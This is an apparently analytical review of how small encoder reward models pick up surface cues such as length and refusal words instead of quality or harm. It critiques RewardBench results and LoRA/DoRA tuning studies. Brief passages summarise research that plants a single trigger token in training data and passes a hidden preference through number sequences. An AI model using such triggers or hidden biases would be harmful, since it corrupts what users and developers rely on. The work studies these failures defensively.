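In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, the target feature always predicted the label perfectly. Preference labels are noisier, so it matters how a network learns when neither feature is a perfect predictor. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with a small network trained from scratch on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The other 16 contained a harder feature that required combining digits nonlinearly and matched the label 90% of the time.

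When the feature that was easier to compute predicted the label no better than guessing, the network used the harder one. But by the time the easier feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network had switched to it, even though the harder feature was more reliable.

Hermann and Lampinen could reliably decode the harder feature from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. The effect was milder in image classifiers. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented colour much more clearly, and shape was harder to decode from some layers than before training. Colour had also been easier to decode from the untrained network.

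None of these networks were pretrained. A pretrained encoder starts with far richer features, and Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT leaves most grammatical information in place. So preference training probably wouldn't erase information about harm this thoroughly in a pretrained encoder. It could still make that information less prominent, and any later round of light tuning would then be less likely to use it.

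### Why a readable cue may be an unused one

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that a network trained to stop using a cue usually represents it more clearly rather than less.

One study fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and two other datasets using several debiasing methods. These methods first train a weak model that mostly learns the spurious cues, then use its predictions to adjust the training of the main model. One method multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if p is 0.9 and 0.49 if p is 0.3. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the cues don't help predict the label.

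Mendelson and Belinkov then probed each network for whether all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. They report compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without the network's representations divided by the number needed with them. Higher compression means the cue is easier to read from the network. The last column shows accuracy on sentence pairs with full word overlap where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

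| BERT | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy when overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Debiased, highest compression | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

The debiased network was much less misled by overlap, yet overlap was easier to read from its hidden states. Strengthening the debiasing by increasing γ also made the cue easier to read. However, across seven combinations of cue and dataset, the correlation between robustness and compression ranged from −0.26 to 0.76, with each figure based on only six to eight networks. On another dataset, two debiased networks were more robust without encoding overlap more clearly.

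A network may need to represent a cue in order to correct for it. Suppose one number in a reward model's hidden state equals quality plus length, and a second equals length alone. A reward head with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts the second from the first, so the score depends only on quality. Without the second number, the head couldn't remove length from the first. Mendelson and Belinkov don't test this mechanism, but it would explain why a cue can become easier to read from the hidden state as its influence falls.

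So length may be easy to read from a reward model whose score ignores it. The fault in the toy encoder described earlier was that its reward head ignored harm, even though harm was readable. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* describes a way to check for this by retraining only the network's last layer on data without the spurious correlation. For a reward model, this would mean fitting a new reward head on pairs where the longer reply is better half the time. If accuracy rises sharply on pairs where the shorter reply is better, the encoder had the information and the old head wasn't using it.

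### Reinforcement learning and feature strength

Features can compete in the same way during a chatbot's RLHF training. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt had a target feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

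When training included no counterexamples, GPT-2 did better on prompts where the features conflicted if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. Across three tasks with increasingly hard targets, GPT-2 needed counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and 50% to earn high rewards on prompts with only the spurious feature. Results were mixed on prompts with only the target, a combination that never appeared in training. On the hardest task, GPT-2 seems to have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues left out runs that failed to reach high reward on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe training that went reasonably well.

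The choice of training method may matter too. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with two methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences. They made the spurious correlation hold in 10% or 90% of the data. Performance was often worse at 90%. The preference methods held up relatively well on mathematical reasoning, but no method was best in every setting.

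More recent experiments have tried to summarize how readily a network adopts a feature in a single number, its feature strength. Researchers trained classifiers on data where two features always went together, such as Spanish code against English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature the classifier had followed. They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, using Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder. The margin by which one feature wins is roughly

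margin ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The margin is in log-odds, so if A had a strength of 8 and B had a strength of 3, the classifier would follow A with odds of about 150 to 1. When the researchers left out a pair and predicted its winner from the other results, they were right 92% of the time for full fine-tuning and 97% for linear probes.

The ranking is worrying for reward models because harmful advice, lying and flattery were among the weakest features, far below the language of the text or odd spelling. Harmfulness became more competitive in a model with 27 billion weights, but small encoders are far below that size. Reward models trained on preferences in which quality varied together with style followed the same ranking. Feature strengths in fine-tuning and in probes had a rank correlation of only 0.63, so a probe is a useful but unreliable guide to which feature fine-tuning will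 pick. The researchers relied heavily on AI tools to run the experiments, and they think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, though they are fairly confident in the overall picture.

### A thousand preference pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs, and the better reply is also longer in 900 of them. Only the other 100 distinguish quality from length. A reward model that always favours the longer reply gets 90% of the pairs right. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when this model scores the longer reply higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Length alone therefore cuts the average loss by more than half, from 0.69 to 0.33.

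During training, each pair changes a feature's weight in proportion to (1 − P) times the difference in that feature between the two replies, where P is the predicted probability of the chosen reply. At the first step, P is 0.5 for every pair. If the replies differ by 1 in length, the total push on the length weight is 0.5 × (900 − 100) = 400. If they also differ by 1 in quality, the total push on the quality weight is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, so quality has the advantage from the start.

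Suppose instead that quality is a tenth as prominent in the hidden state, so the replies differ in quality by only 0.1. The push on the quality weight is then 50. The length weight grows eight times as fast and multiplies a difference ten times as large, so after one step length affects the score 80 times as much as quality does, and the model gets all 100 conflicting pairs wrong.

Learning length also makes the model learn quality more slowly. Once the model predicts the longer reply with 90% probability, the 900 easy pairs each contribute little, and the total push on the quality weight falls from 50 to 18. Half of what remains comes from the 100 conflicting pairs. The model would learn quality if training ran long enough, because quality is the only feature that fits every pair. A developer who makes one or two passes over the data might stop well before that.

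Labelling errors make this worse. If the crowdworkers pick the wrong reply in a random 10% of pairs, they choose the shorter reply in 180 pairs, 90 of them by mistake, so half of the apparent evidence against length is noise. Length then matches 82% of the labels and quality matches 90%, which is close to the case where Hermann and Lampinen's network relied on the easier feature.

This dataset's counterexample rate of 10% falls within the range that Lovering and colleagues tested, where some networks had already adopted the target feature and others hadn't. The feature-strength experiments suggest that the number of counterexamples matters more than their share. If so, collecting another 200 pairs in which the shorter reply is better should help more than discarding pairs in which the longer reply is better. In the same experiments, adding a whole group of texts with one of the missing combinations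 usually shifted the classifier to the intended feature, but it failed when the gap in feature strength was large, mostly for features such as lying.

### What follows for light tuning

Lovering and colleagues updated all the weights, so applying their account to LoRA or frozen layers is an inference. With a frozen encoder, the reward head has to use each feature at its existing prominence, so a quality difference of 0.1 in the example above stays at 0.1. Full fine-tuning can make quality more prominent, though it can do the same for length. Light tuning should therefore depend more on what pretraining made easy to read. This would help if harm is already easier to read than length, but otherwise the developer would need more conflicting pairs. LoRA lies between a frozen encoder and full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that on a large body of code, a decoder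 tuned with LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to match full fine-tuning on 4 billion, which fits the idea that small corrections are slower to build new features.

Direct tests with LoRA give mixed results. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) trained three decoders to detect toxic comments, using data in which mentions of certain identity groups correlate with the toxic label. They measured the accuracy gap between examples that fit this correlation and those that don't. LoRA at ranks from 16 to 256 left about the same gap as full fine-tuning. Compressing the weight changes *after* full fine-tuning worked better. On this and three other datasets, keeping only the largest components of each change narrowed the gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Sun and Troitskii suggest that full fine-tuning puts the shortcut mostly in the smaller components, whereas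 LoRA has to fit the task and the shortcut into the same few directions. They haven't examined those components directly.

Fine-tuning setups that use very few resources may be more vulnerable to surface cues. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) inserted a single token that went with one label during training. In one test, a model trained without the token divided 25,000 texts into classes of 14,003 and 10,997. After training with a date token tied to the first class, the model assigned 24,686 texts to that class. The token was a very easy feature to learn, similar in kind to a stock apology in refusals. *LoRA Users Beware* reports that when the token was inserted aggressively, the LoRA setups that used the fewest resources depended on it most.

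*FiLoRA* (2026) found that both full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA gave unstable predictions when spurious cues were removed. Light tuning may also preserve faults from pretraining. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that LoRA-tuned models kept some of the base model's toxicity and biases, and behaved more like fully fine-tuned models as the rank increased.

The best evidence for light tuning comes from *Belief-Sim* (2026), which used decoders to predict how susceptible different groups are to misinformation. When the experimenters removed a shortcut feature, models with only a tuned head almost never changed their predictions. On one dataset, a fully tuned Qwen model changed 11% of its predictions, and the head-tuned version changed none. This is consistent with the account if the intended feature was already easy to read. The test provides little evidence about cues the experimenters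 didn't remove.

Freezing the lower layers would keep them from learning a new surface cue, but it wouldn't keep a reward head from using length. In image networks, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier blocks did more to encode spurious features during fine-tuning, while later blocks were more responsible for losing the intended ones. Length, however, is available before any training. Mendelson and Belinkov's probes for sentence length reached a compression of 2.2 on pretrained BERT and 3.0 on BERT with random weights, so a reward head can use length even if the encoder has learned nothing.

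## ModernBERT reward models tuned with low-rank updates and frozen lower layers

TinyRM, a family of small reward models that Pan trained in 2025, is the strongest evidence so far that light tuning can draw out abilities an encoder already has. Pan started from the 150-million and 400-million-parameter versions of ModernBERT and trained separate models for chat, reasoning (mathematics and code) and safety. The larger reasoning model matched a 70-billion-parameter decoder on reasoning. The best reasoning runs used DoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and Pan took this as a sign that ModernBERT already had the ability and tuning only elicited it.

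### A fill-in-the-blank question

Pan first tried the usual design, which pools the hidden states and adds a classification head, and then a version that labels every token of a reply as chosen or rejected. Both did worse than a third format, in which the model reads an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", then both replies, numbered 0 and 1, and then a sentence identifying the better reply, with its number left blank. Training raises the probability of the correct number.

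ModernBERT learned to fill blanks in pretraining, so it already has an output layer that scores every possible word. If we ignore a small processing step before that layer, the preference for choice 0 over choice 1 is

log-odds = h_blank · (e₀ − e₁)

where h_blank is the hidden state at the blank, and e₀ and e₁ are the output weights for "0" and "1". This has the same form as a reward head, except that the weights come from pretraining instead of starting at random. Averaging has an extra drawback for code. If a bug strongly affects only 10 of a program's 500 hidden states, the average dilutes its effect fifty-fold.

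These explanations for why pooling did worse are guesses. Pan gives no scores for the rejected formats and doesn't say whether the pooled versions also received both replies as input. Warner, one of ModernBERT's developers, reports that for an instruction-tuned ModernBERT, the fill-in-the-blank output was "better or nearly equal" to classification heads after fine-tuning. So the output layer alone may not explain a large gap, and having both replies as input could explain some of it.

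A model that only compares replies isn't strictly a reward model, because it doesn't score replies individually. Picking the best of 16 candidates in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons of two replies each, so the model processes 30 replies, nearly twice as many as if it scored each candidate once.

### The RewardBench results

Pan tested the models on RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a set of preference pairs in which people have checked that one reply is better. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

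| Model | Weights | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large specialists | 400 million | 78.8 | 91.2 (DoRA) | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| ModernBERT-large, one model for all domains | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| ModernBERT-base specialists | 150 million | 73.5 | 83.3 (DoRA) | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM (decoder) | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
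| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (encoder) | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |

The specialist's 0.6-point lead over the 70-billion-weight decoder on reasoning is within sampling error, but even a tie is remarkable given the difference in size. The comparison favours TinyRM, which reads both replies together, whereas the official RewardBench procedure scores each reply separately, as Pan acknowledges. Seeing both replies isn't enough for a good result, though, since PairRM, another 400-million-weight model that reads both, scored 49.0 on reasoning in Lambert and colleagues' tests, about the same as guessing. Pan's 54,600 reasoning pairs for training probably mattered a lot.

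The all-domain model is a problem for the latent-ability account. It was trained on all the specialists' data, with a suitable instruction for each domain, yet scored 14.5 points lower on reasoning. If ModernBERT already represented all three judgments, a single round of tuning should have been able to connect each one to the output. Averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good generalist either. However, the all-domain model wasn't tuned with DoRA, so the tuning method could partly explain its lower reasoning score.

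A preference for refusals alone is unlikely to explain the safety score. Refusing is the better choice in 490 of the 740 safety pairs, so a model that always preferred refusals would score 66%. To reach 89.3%, the specialist must have been right on at least 68% of the other 250 pairs, where the prompt contains an alarming word but should be answered.

I would put much less weight on the chat score, which merges an easy set with a hard one. 

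The official benchmark has 358 easy pairs and 456 hard ones, while Pan's copies on Hugging Face have about 2,490 and 464. If Pan weighted the sets by those sizes, the easy pairs made up 84% of the score, and a model could reach 79% by getting 90% of the easy pairs right and only 20% of the hard ones. Many of the hard pairs contrast a good answer with a polished reply to a slightly different question, so they would have been the most useful test of whether the specialist relies on surface features.

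These 2025 scores all come from a benchmark that is now close to its ceiling. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, listed overall scores of up to 93.6 in February 2026. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) replaces the recycled prompts with new ones written by people. An earlier version of that paper, *RewardEval*, reports that models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, doesn't class it as saturated. Pan reports no results on *RewardBench 2*.

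### Surface cues in the reasoning pairs

Each mathematics pair in RewardBench contains a correct solution written by a person and an incorrect one written by a language model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that people often skip steps, so the human and model solutions look different regardless of correctness. *AceMath* (2024), which presents a set of mathematics models, suggests that this difference may partly explain why some reward models score above 95%.

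Individual results fit this suspicion. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model got only 4.3% of the mathematics pairs right. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the model must have favoured something typical of the wrong solutions, perhaps their length. A small decoder from the same project got 95.1% on mathematics but only 49% to 68% on code, depending on the programming language. Kim and colleagues then built a test in which a model had to score a correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, above nine wrong ones. On this test, the small decoder did worse than a model from the bottom of the RewardBench ranking.

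Pan doesn't report mathematics and code separately, but a style cue in the mathematics pairs could explain only part of the specialist's 91.2% average. RewardBench weights the two halves equally, so even if the specialist got every mathematics pair right through style alone, it would still need 82.4% on code. The code pairs contrast a working program with a buggy one, which leaves less room for differences in style.

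However, the code pairs may also contain cues. The DeBERTa model got 100% of the Python pairs right but 0.6% of the C++ pairs, and an ability to find bugs could not explain that result. Either the two programs in each pair differ in form in a regular way within each language, or the scoring went wrong for that model.

### Why the DoRA result doesn't establish latent ability

Pan argues that if a low-rank method beats full fine-tuning, the number of trainable weights can't be what limits reasoning, so the ability must largely be present before fine-tuning. The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow, because DoRA could also do better by overfitting less or because the search found better settings for it.

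Pan used a Bayesian search, which picks each new combination of settings based on earlier results, to vary the learning rate, the DoRA rank, the number of frozen layers and the wording of the instruction together. Such a search is good at finding a strong model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of DoRA because the other settings change too. Pan leaves a controlled comparison with and without DoRA to future work and gives no score for the best fully tuned reasoning specialist.

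The correction wasn't especially small either. The reasoning specialists used DoRA at rank 128, which trains 263,168 weights for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, about a quarter of the number in the matrix itself. Correcting four such matrices in each of 16 layers would take about 17 million weights, which is plenty to learn something new from 54,600 pairs. The chat and safety specialists didn't use DoRA.

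The frozen layers don't help to locate the ability, because the best settings followed no pattern across the two sizes.

| Specialist | Frozen layers in the large model (of 28) | Frozen layers in the base model (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 26 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 12 | 17 |
| Safety | 7 | 12 |

The large chat specialist trained only its top two layers, while the base one trained all but its bottom two. If chat judgments lay at a particular relative depth, these choices should have been more alike. More likely, performance doesn't depend much on how many layers are frozen, which fits the finding that fine-tuning mostly changes upper layers. For image networks, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* concludes that the choice of layers to freeze to block shortcuts has to suit the dataset and architecture.

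Pan also doesn't say whether the order of the choices was randomized, so the scores may have been raised by position bias, which inflated Kirin's first results. The better reply can't always have been choice 0, because the model would then have learned to answer "0" every time and scored nearly 100%, but a partial imbalance is still possible.

Pan didn't probe any layers before or after tuning, and says the success of DoRA and freezing offers only "speculative glimpses" of the underlying processes.

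Even direct evidence of a latent ability wouldn't show that the tuned model uses it. Sun and Troitskii fully fine-tuned a small decoder on film reviews, putting a marker in front of every negative review and no positive one. Before tuning, the decoder could classify reviews with about 87% accuracy. After tuning, it relied on the marker instead, and it scored about 51% on a test that balanced the marker across both classes.

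### How low-rank and full fine-tuning differ

The weights suggest that low-rank tuning reuses less of what is already in a network than full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) studied the encoder RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, as well as several LLaMA decoders. They broke weight matrices down into directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions, while LoRA added strong new ones nearly at right angles to all the old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new directions intruder dimensions.

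In RoBERTa, intruder dimensions appeared consistently at ranks up to 16. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but were absent at rank 2,048 after training on mathematics. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derives how strong a correction must be to create one in a given layer. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes so widely that it stays far below this threshold.

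An intruder dimension may carry information the model already had rather than a new ability. A rank-1 correction computes one weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and uses it to scale a fixed vector, which is added to the layer's output. If pretraining had already put information about correctness into that sum, the correction would only pass it on. Examining the weights isn't enough to tell this apart from a newly learned cue, so the hidden states need probing too.

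LoRA also usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. All the RoBERTa networks reached equivalent accuracy on their tasks, but those tuned with LoRA kept more of their original ability to predict text. With some learning rates and scaling choices, however, LoRA caused more forgetting. Shrinking the intruder dimensions after training restored much of the lost ability with little loss in task performance. Two reward models with the same benchmark score could therefore behave quite differently on unfamiliar text.

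Low-rank tuning does not generally protect against spurious cues. Mateos Salles, who also worked on *LoRA Users Beware*, found that a higher rank increased reliance on an inserted cue when the training data was lightly corrupted, but reduced it when the corruption was aggressive.

Low-rank tuning can pass on biases that a reader of the data can't see, and can do so more strongly than full fine-tuning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, told a language model to love cats and had it write number sequences, then trained another copy of the model on 25,800 of them. The copy named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after rank-1 LoRA. The effect weakened steadily as the rank rose to 256. Low-rank tuning also passed on more of a hidden preference when they selected preference pairs from an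 existing dataset to fit that preference.

Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the update favours simpler solutions, and that these express the hidden bias more strongly. They tested models that generate text rather than judge it, so the same may not happen in an encoder. If it does, a slight, consistent bias in the preference pairs could affect a lightly tuned reward model more than a fully tuned one.

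### An experiment on the reasoning specialist

To separate a judgment from a cue, a researcher would need new pairs that differ only in correctness. For mathematics, one language model could write many solutions to each problem, and the researcher would keep a right and a wrong one with the same length and number of steps. For code, changing one operator in a working program would be enough to produce the wrong answer. In a second set, the correct answer should have the style that usually goes with wrong answers, so that the cue is misleading. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues use a related method in *reWordBench*, rewriting benchmark inputs in ways that preserve their meaning or ranking.

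The researcher would then test Pan's specialist on these pairs in both orders. They would also fit probes to every layer of the original ModernBERT, using the hidden state at the blank. They would need to train and test the probes on different problems and use an untrained ModernBERT as the baseline.

| Probe on original ModernBERT | Tuned specialist on new pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
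| High | High | Tuning drew out an existing judgment |
| Near chance | High | Tuning taught the judgment, or made it much easier to read |
| High | Near chance | The judgment was there, but the specialist uses a cue |
| Near chance | Near chance | The specialist uses a cue, with no sign of an existing judgment |

A low probe score is the hardest result to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that a little tuning would make readable. Retraining on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 matched pairs would help. If 500 pairs were nearly enough, the encoder probably already encoded most of the judgment, whereas steady gains up to 50,000 would suggest it was still learning. Running DoRA and full fine-tuning at each size, with equal hyperparameter tuning, would also provide the missing comparison between them. Pan has released the reasoning specialists on Hugging Face, so testing them on the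 new pairs would require no training.

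## DeBERTa tuned on HH-RLHF with and without hand-made features

Pan's models read both replies at once. On HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra tested the more usual design, in which an encoder with LoRA corrections in its attention layers scores one reply at a time. They then added four hand-made features to the score: the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how close its meaning is to the prompt's. Their best model, a DeBERTa reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, then ranked 83% of test pairs correctly, up from 72%.

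A gain that large would mean that a tuned encoder misses some very simple signals that predict people's choices, which is doubtful for several reasons.

### How the features enter the score

The features add two terms to the usual score w · h, where h is the pooled vector:

r = w · h + φ · f + Σ ψ_ij h_i f_j

The vector f contains the four feature values, and φ contains one weight for each. The last term multiplies every number in h by every feature and gives each product its own weight ψ_ij. In DeBERTa-large, h has 1,024 numbers, so this term needs 4,096 weights.

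With φ alone, a refusal would get the same bonus in every conversation. The product term lets the bonus depend on the text. If one number in h is 1 for dangerous requests and −1 for harmless ones, a positive ψ for that number raises the bonus for refusing dangerous requests and lowers it for refusing harmless ones.

Two of the features come from other trained networks. Oprea and Bâra measured toxicity with Detoxify, a library of ready-made classifiers, and similarity with a small sentence encoder.

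### The reported gains

This table gives the results for the OpenAssistant model. ROC-AUC is the chance that a chosen reply scores higher than a rejected one when both are picked at random, usually from different conversations, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Input to the score | ROC-AUC | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
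| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and all four features | 0.84 | 83% |

Each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point, so the choice of test pairs can't explain most of these gains. Accuracy can also vary between training runs, and Oprea and Bâra don't report repeated runs.

All ten models tested, five of them encoders, gained 7 to 11 points of accuracy from the hand-made features. DeBERTa-base, which had no earlier reward training, rose from 66% to 74% in accuracy and from 0.64 to 0.73 in ROC-AUC.

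Oprea and Bâra conclude that text representations capture meaning but may miss explicit signals such as length and refusal. Length is a poor example, since Mendelson and Belinkov's probes could recover it from BERT before any fine-tuning. The toxicity gain may also come from extra training data, because the added score comes from Detoxify, which was trained on comments that people had labelled as toxic.

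Oprea and Bâra also stress that the features work together, because using all four helps more than using any one alone. But the four separate gains in ROC-AUC add up to 0.16, while the joint gain is only 0.10, so the features seem to overlap more than they reinforce each other.

Oddly, the F1 score is also exactly 0.02 below the ROC-AUC in all 20 results (ten models, each with and without features). The gap should vary from model to model, because F1 depends on the cutoff between good and bad replies and ROC-AUC doesn't. The paper defines pairwise accuracy clearly, but its definition of ROC-AUC treats each pair as one yes-or-no outcome for which "yes" is always correct. ROC-AUC needs examples of both classes, so Oprea and Bâra must have calculated it in some other way.

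### Earlier training on the same dataset

The text-only 72% doesn't measure what LoRA can draw out of a pretrained encoder, because the OpenAssistant model had already trained on HH-RLHF.

*Reward model trained from human feedback*, the model card for the earlier version of OpenAssistant's large DeBERTa reward model, lists three training datasets: comparisons of summaries, comparisons of answers researched on the web, and synthetic replies. HH-RLHF isn't among them. The model got 99.94% of the synthetic pairs right, but according to the card, some surface pattern probably gives away the better reply.

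Oprea and Bâra used version 2, which was trained on HH-RLHF as well as the three older datasets, according to *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024). Revel and colleagues ran both versions on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. The earlier version agreed with people's choices in 57% of pairs and version 2 in 74%. Accuracy on training pairs can be somewhat inflated, but version 2 probably already had close to 72% accuracy on the test set before Oprea and Bâra tuned it.

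Revel and colleagues also measured what the extra training changed. They had GPT-4 label every final reply for properties such as harmlessness, then estimated how much each property added to the score with the prompt and the other properties held fixed. A harmless reply scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one in the earlier version, but 2.09 points higher in version 2. The encoder may have represented harm all along, but its earlier reward training had taught it to score harmless replies lower.

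Plain DeBERTa-base is therefore the better test of light tuning, and its 66% is much less impressive. It also has only about 86 million weights, compared with 435 million for the larger model. A run with plain DeBERTa-large would show how much of the six-point difference comes from size and how much from the earlier training, but Oprea and Bâra don't include one.

### Word attributions in two conversations

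To see which words influence the model's decisions, Oprea and Bâra used two methods that assign each word a share of the score, called its attribution. LIME deletes random words from a text many times, records the score each time, and fits a linear model to the results. A word's weight in that linear model is its attribution. SHAP averages how much the score changes when a word is added to different subsets of the other words.

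Suppose a reply scores 0 without the words "alcohol" and "mindfulness", 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 1.1 with both. Adding "alcohol" raises the score by 0.2 when "mindfulness" is absent and by 0.8 when it is present, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.5. The value for "mindfulness" is 0.6. The two values add up to 1.1, but we can't tell from them that most of the score came from the two words appearing together.

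In the main example, a user says they feel much better when drunk. The chosen reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead of alcohol. The rejected reply says the assistant is glad the user enjoys drinking and asks how they feel without it.

| Reply | Words that raise the score (SHAP) | Words that lower it (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | alcohol +0.72, mindfulness +0.29, using +0.29, deep +0.20, breaths +0.20, stressed +0.17 | emotions −0.15 |
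| Rejected | alcohol +0.14, glad +0.09, ask +0.04 | drink −0.14, feel −0.08, enjoying −0.03 |

Oprea and Bâra take this as evidence that the model responds to safety and support in context rather than to isolated keywords. The values for "alcohol" show that the word has no fixed effect on the score. But the rest of the table fits a much cruder explanation equally well, that the model has learned that words like "mindfulness" and "breaths" tend to appear in preferred replies. The chosen reply is also longer than the rejected one, at 50 words to 20, so a model that favoured length alone would make the same choice. Word attributions have no separate entry for length and would spread its effect over the words.

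The precision of the values is also misleading. "Using" and "mindfulness" get the same credit to four decimal places, as do "deep" and "breaths", probably because the software removed each phrase as a unit and split the credit equally among its words.

The other example is harder to reconcile with a judgment about safety. A user asks for pranks to play on "a nerd at school". The chosen reply suggests tricking someone gullible into handing over a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling a locker with dog poop. LIME gives "gullible" −0.0035 and "poop" −0.0029. Oprea and Bâra attribute the preference to less explicit harm in the chosen reply. But "gullible", which has the most negative weight, is in the chosen reply, and all these weights are tiny compared with the 0.087 that LIME gave "calm" in the alcohol example. Theft also isn't obviously the safer suggestion.

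Attributions like these can show that a model relies on a bad cue. If "sorry" had the largest weight in thousands of replies, a developer would know what to investigate. But attributions can't establish that a model understands context, and certainly not from two conversations. A better test would keep the vocabulary and reverse the advice: "Skip the deep breaths and mindfulness when you feel stressed, and turn to alcohol to calm down." If that reply still scored well, the model would be responding to the words rather than the meaning.

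### A refusal flag with equal rates

Oprea and Bâra found refusals in about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected replies. Such a feature can't rank pairs by itself. Let p be the share of chosen replies with the refusal flag and q the share of rejected ones. A rule that always prefers refusals is right when only the chosen reply has the flag, wrong when only the rejected reply has it, and must guess when the two match. The share of pairs it gets right outright, minus the share it gets wrong, equals p − q, however the flags are distributed among the pairs. So

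accuracy = 50% + (p − q) / 2

If the rates differ by one point, the best possible accuracy is 50.5%.

The flag could still help when combined with the text. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, only the chosen reply refuses in 100 and only the rejected reply refuses in another 100. The simple rule gets 50% right, guessing on the other 800. But if the first 100 all involve dangerous requests and the second 100 all involve harmless ones, a model that can tell the requests apart gets all 200 right, and its accuracy rises to 60%. The flag could also correct a text score that rates refusals too high or too low.

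Both routes require the text-only model to have handled refusals badly, even though its input includes the words of the refusal. Revel and colleagues found that version 2 of the OpenAssistant model already scored refusals 0.61 points higher than other replies. The model might still reward refusals in the wrong conversations, so the two-point gain isn't impossible. The gain could also come from a flaw in the setup. For example, if the software rescaled the feature separately for the chosen and rejected replies, the values would differ slightly between the groups and reveal the label.

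The flag applies to 72% of replies, so it must be detecting something other than refusals. GPT-4 identified only 4.8% of the final replies as refusals, in both groups, and Chehbouni and colleagues found proper refusals uncommon even among the chosen harmlessness conversations.

It may come from the earlier turns of the conversation. Oprea and Bâra give a mean length of 956 characters for chosen replies and 940 for rejected ones. Chehbouni and colleagues counted about 73 tokens in the average chosen reply and 155 in the prompt before it. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 290 characters for the reply alone and 910 for the prompt and reply together, so Oprea and Bâra's figures seem to describe whole conversations.

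That would also explain why the "replies" were so similar in meaning to their prompts (mostly scoring around 0.75 to 0.85), since each text would contain its own prompt. If Oprea and Bâra computed the training features the same way, the refusal flag would usually be identical for both replies in a pair and could change very few rankings.

### Opposite length differences in the two halves

The chosen replies are on average 16 characters, or about three words, longer than the rejected ones. In Kirin's counts the rejected replies were slightly longer, so even the direction of the difference may depend on the sample. The earlier turns are the same for both replies, so they don't affect this difference.

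The mean difference in length limits accuracy less strictly than the rates of a yes-or-no feature do, because a few extreme pairs can hide a consistent pattern in the others. But if the differences were normally distributed with a standard deviation of, say, 300 characters, always picking the longer reply would be right only 52% of the time.

Length is more useful within each part of the dataset than across the whole. Chehbouni and colleagues give average lengths for the full training set and for its helpfulness part, so the averages for the harmlessness part can be worked out by subtraction.

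| Part of the training set | Pairs | Chosen reply (tokens) | Rejected reply (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 118,263 | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| Harmlessness (calculated) | 42,537 | about 39 | about 50 |
| Everything | 160,800 | 72.7 | 69.6 |

People preferred longer replies when they wanted help and shorter ones when they were trying to provoke the model, so the two preferences nearly cancel out in the overall average. A model can easily distinguish the two kinds of conversation by topic, such as recipes or crime, and the product term in the formula lets it reward longer replies in the first kind and shorter ones in the second.

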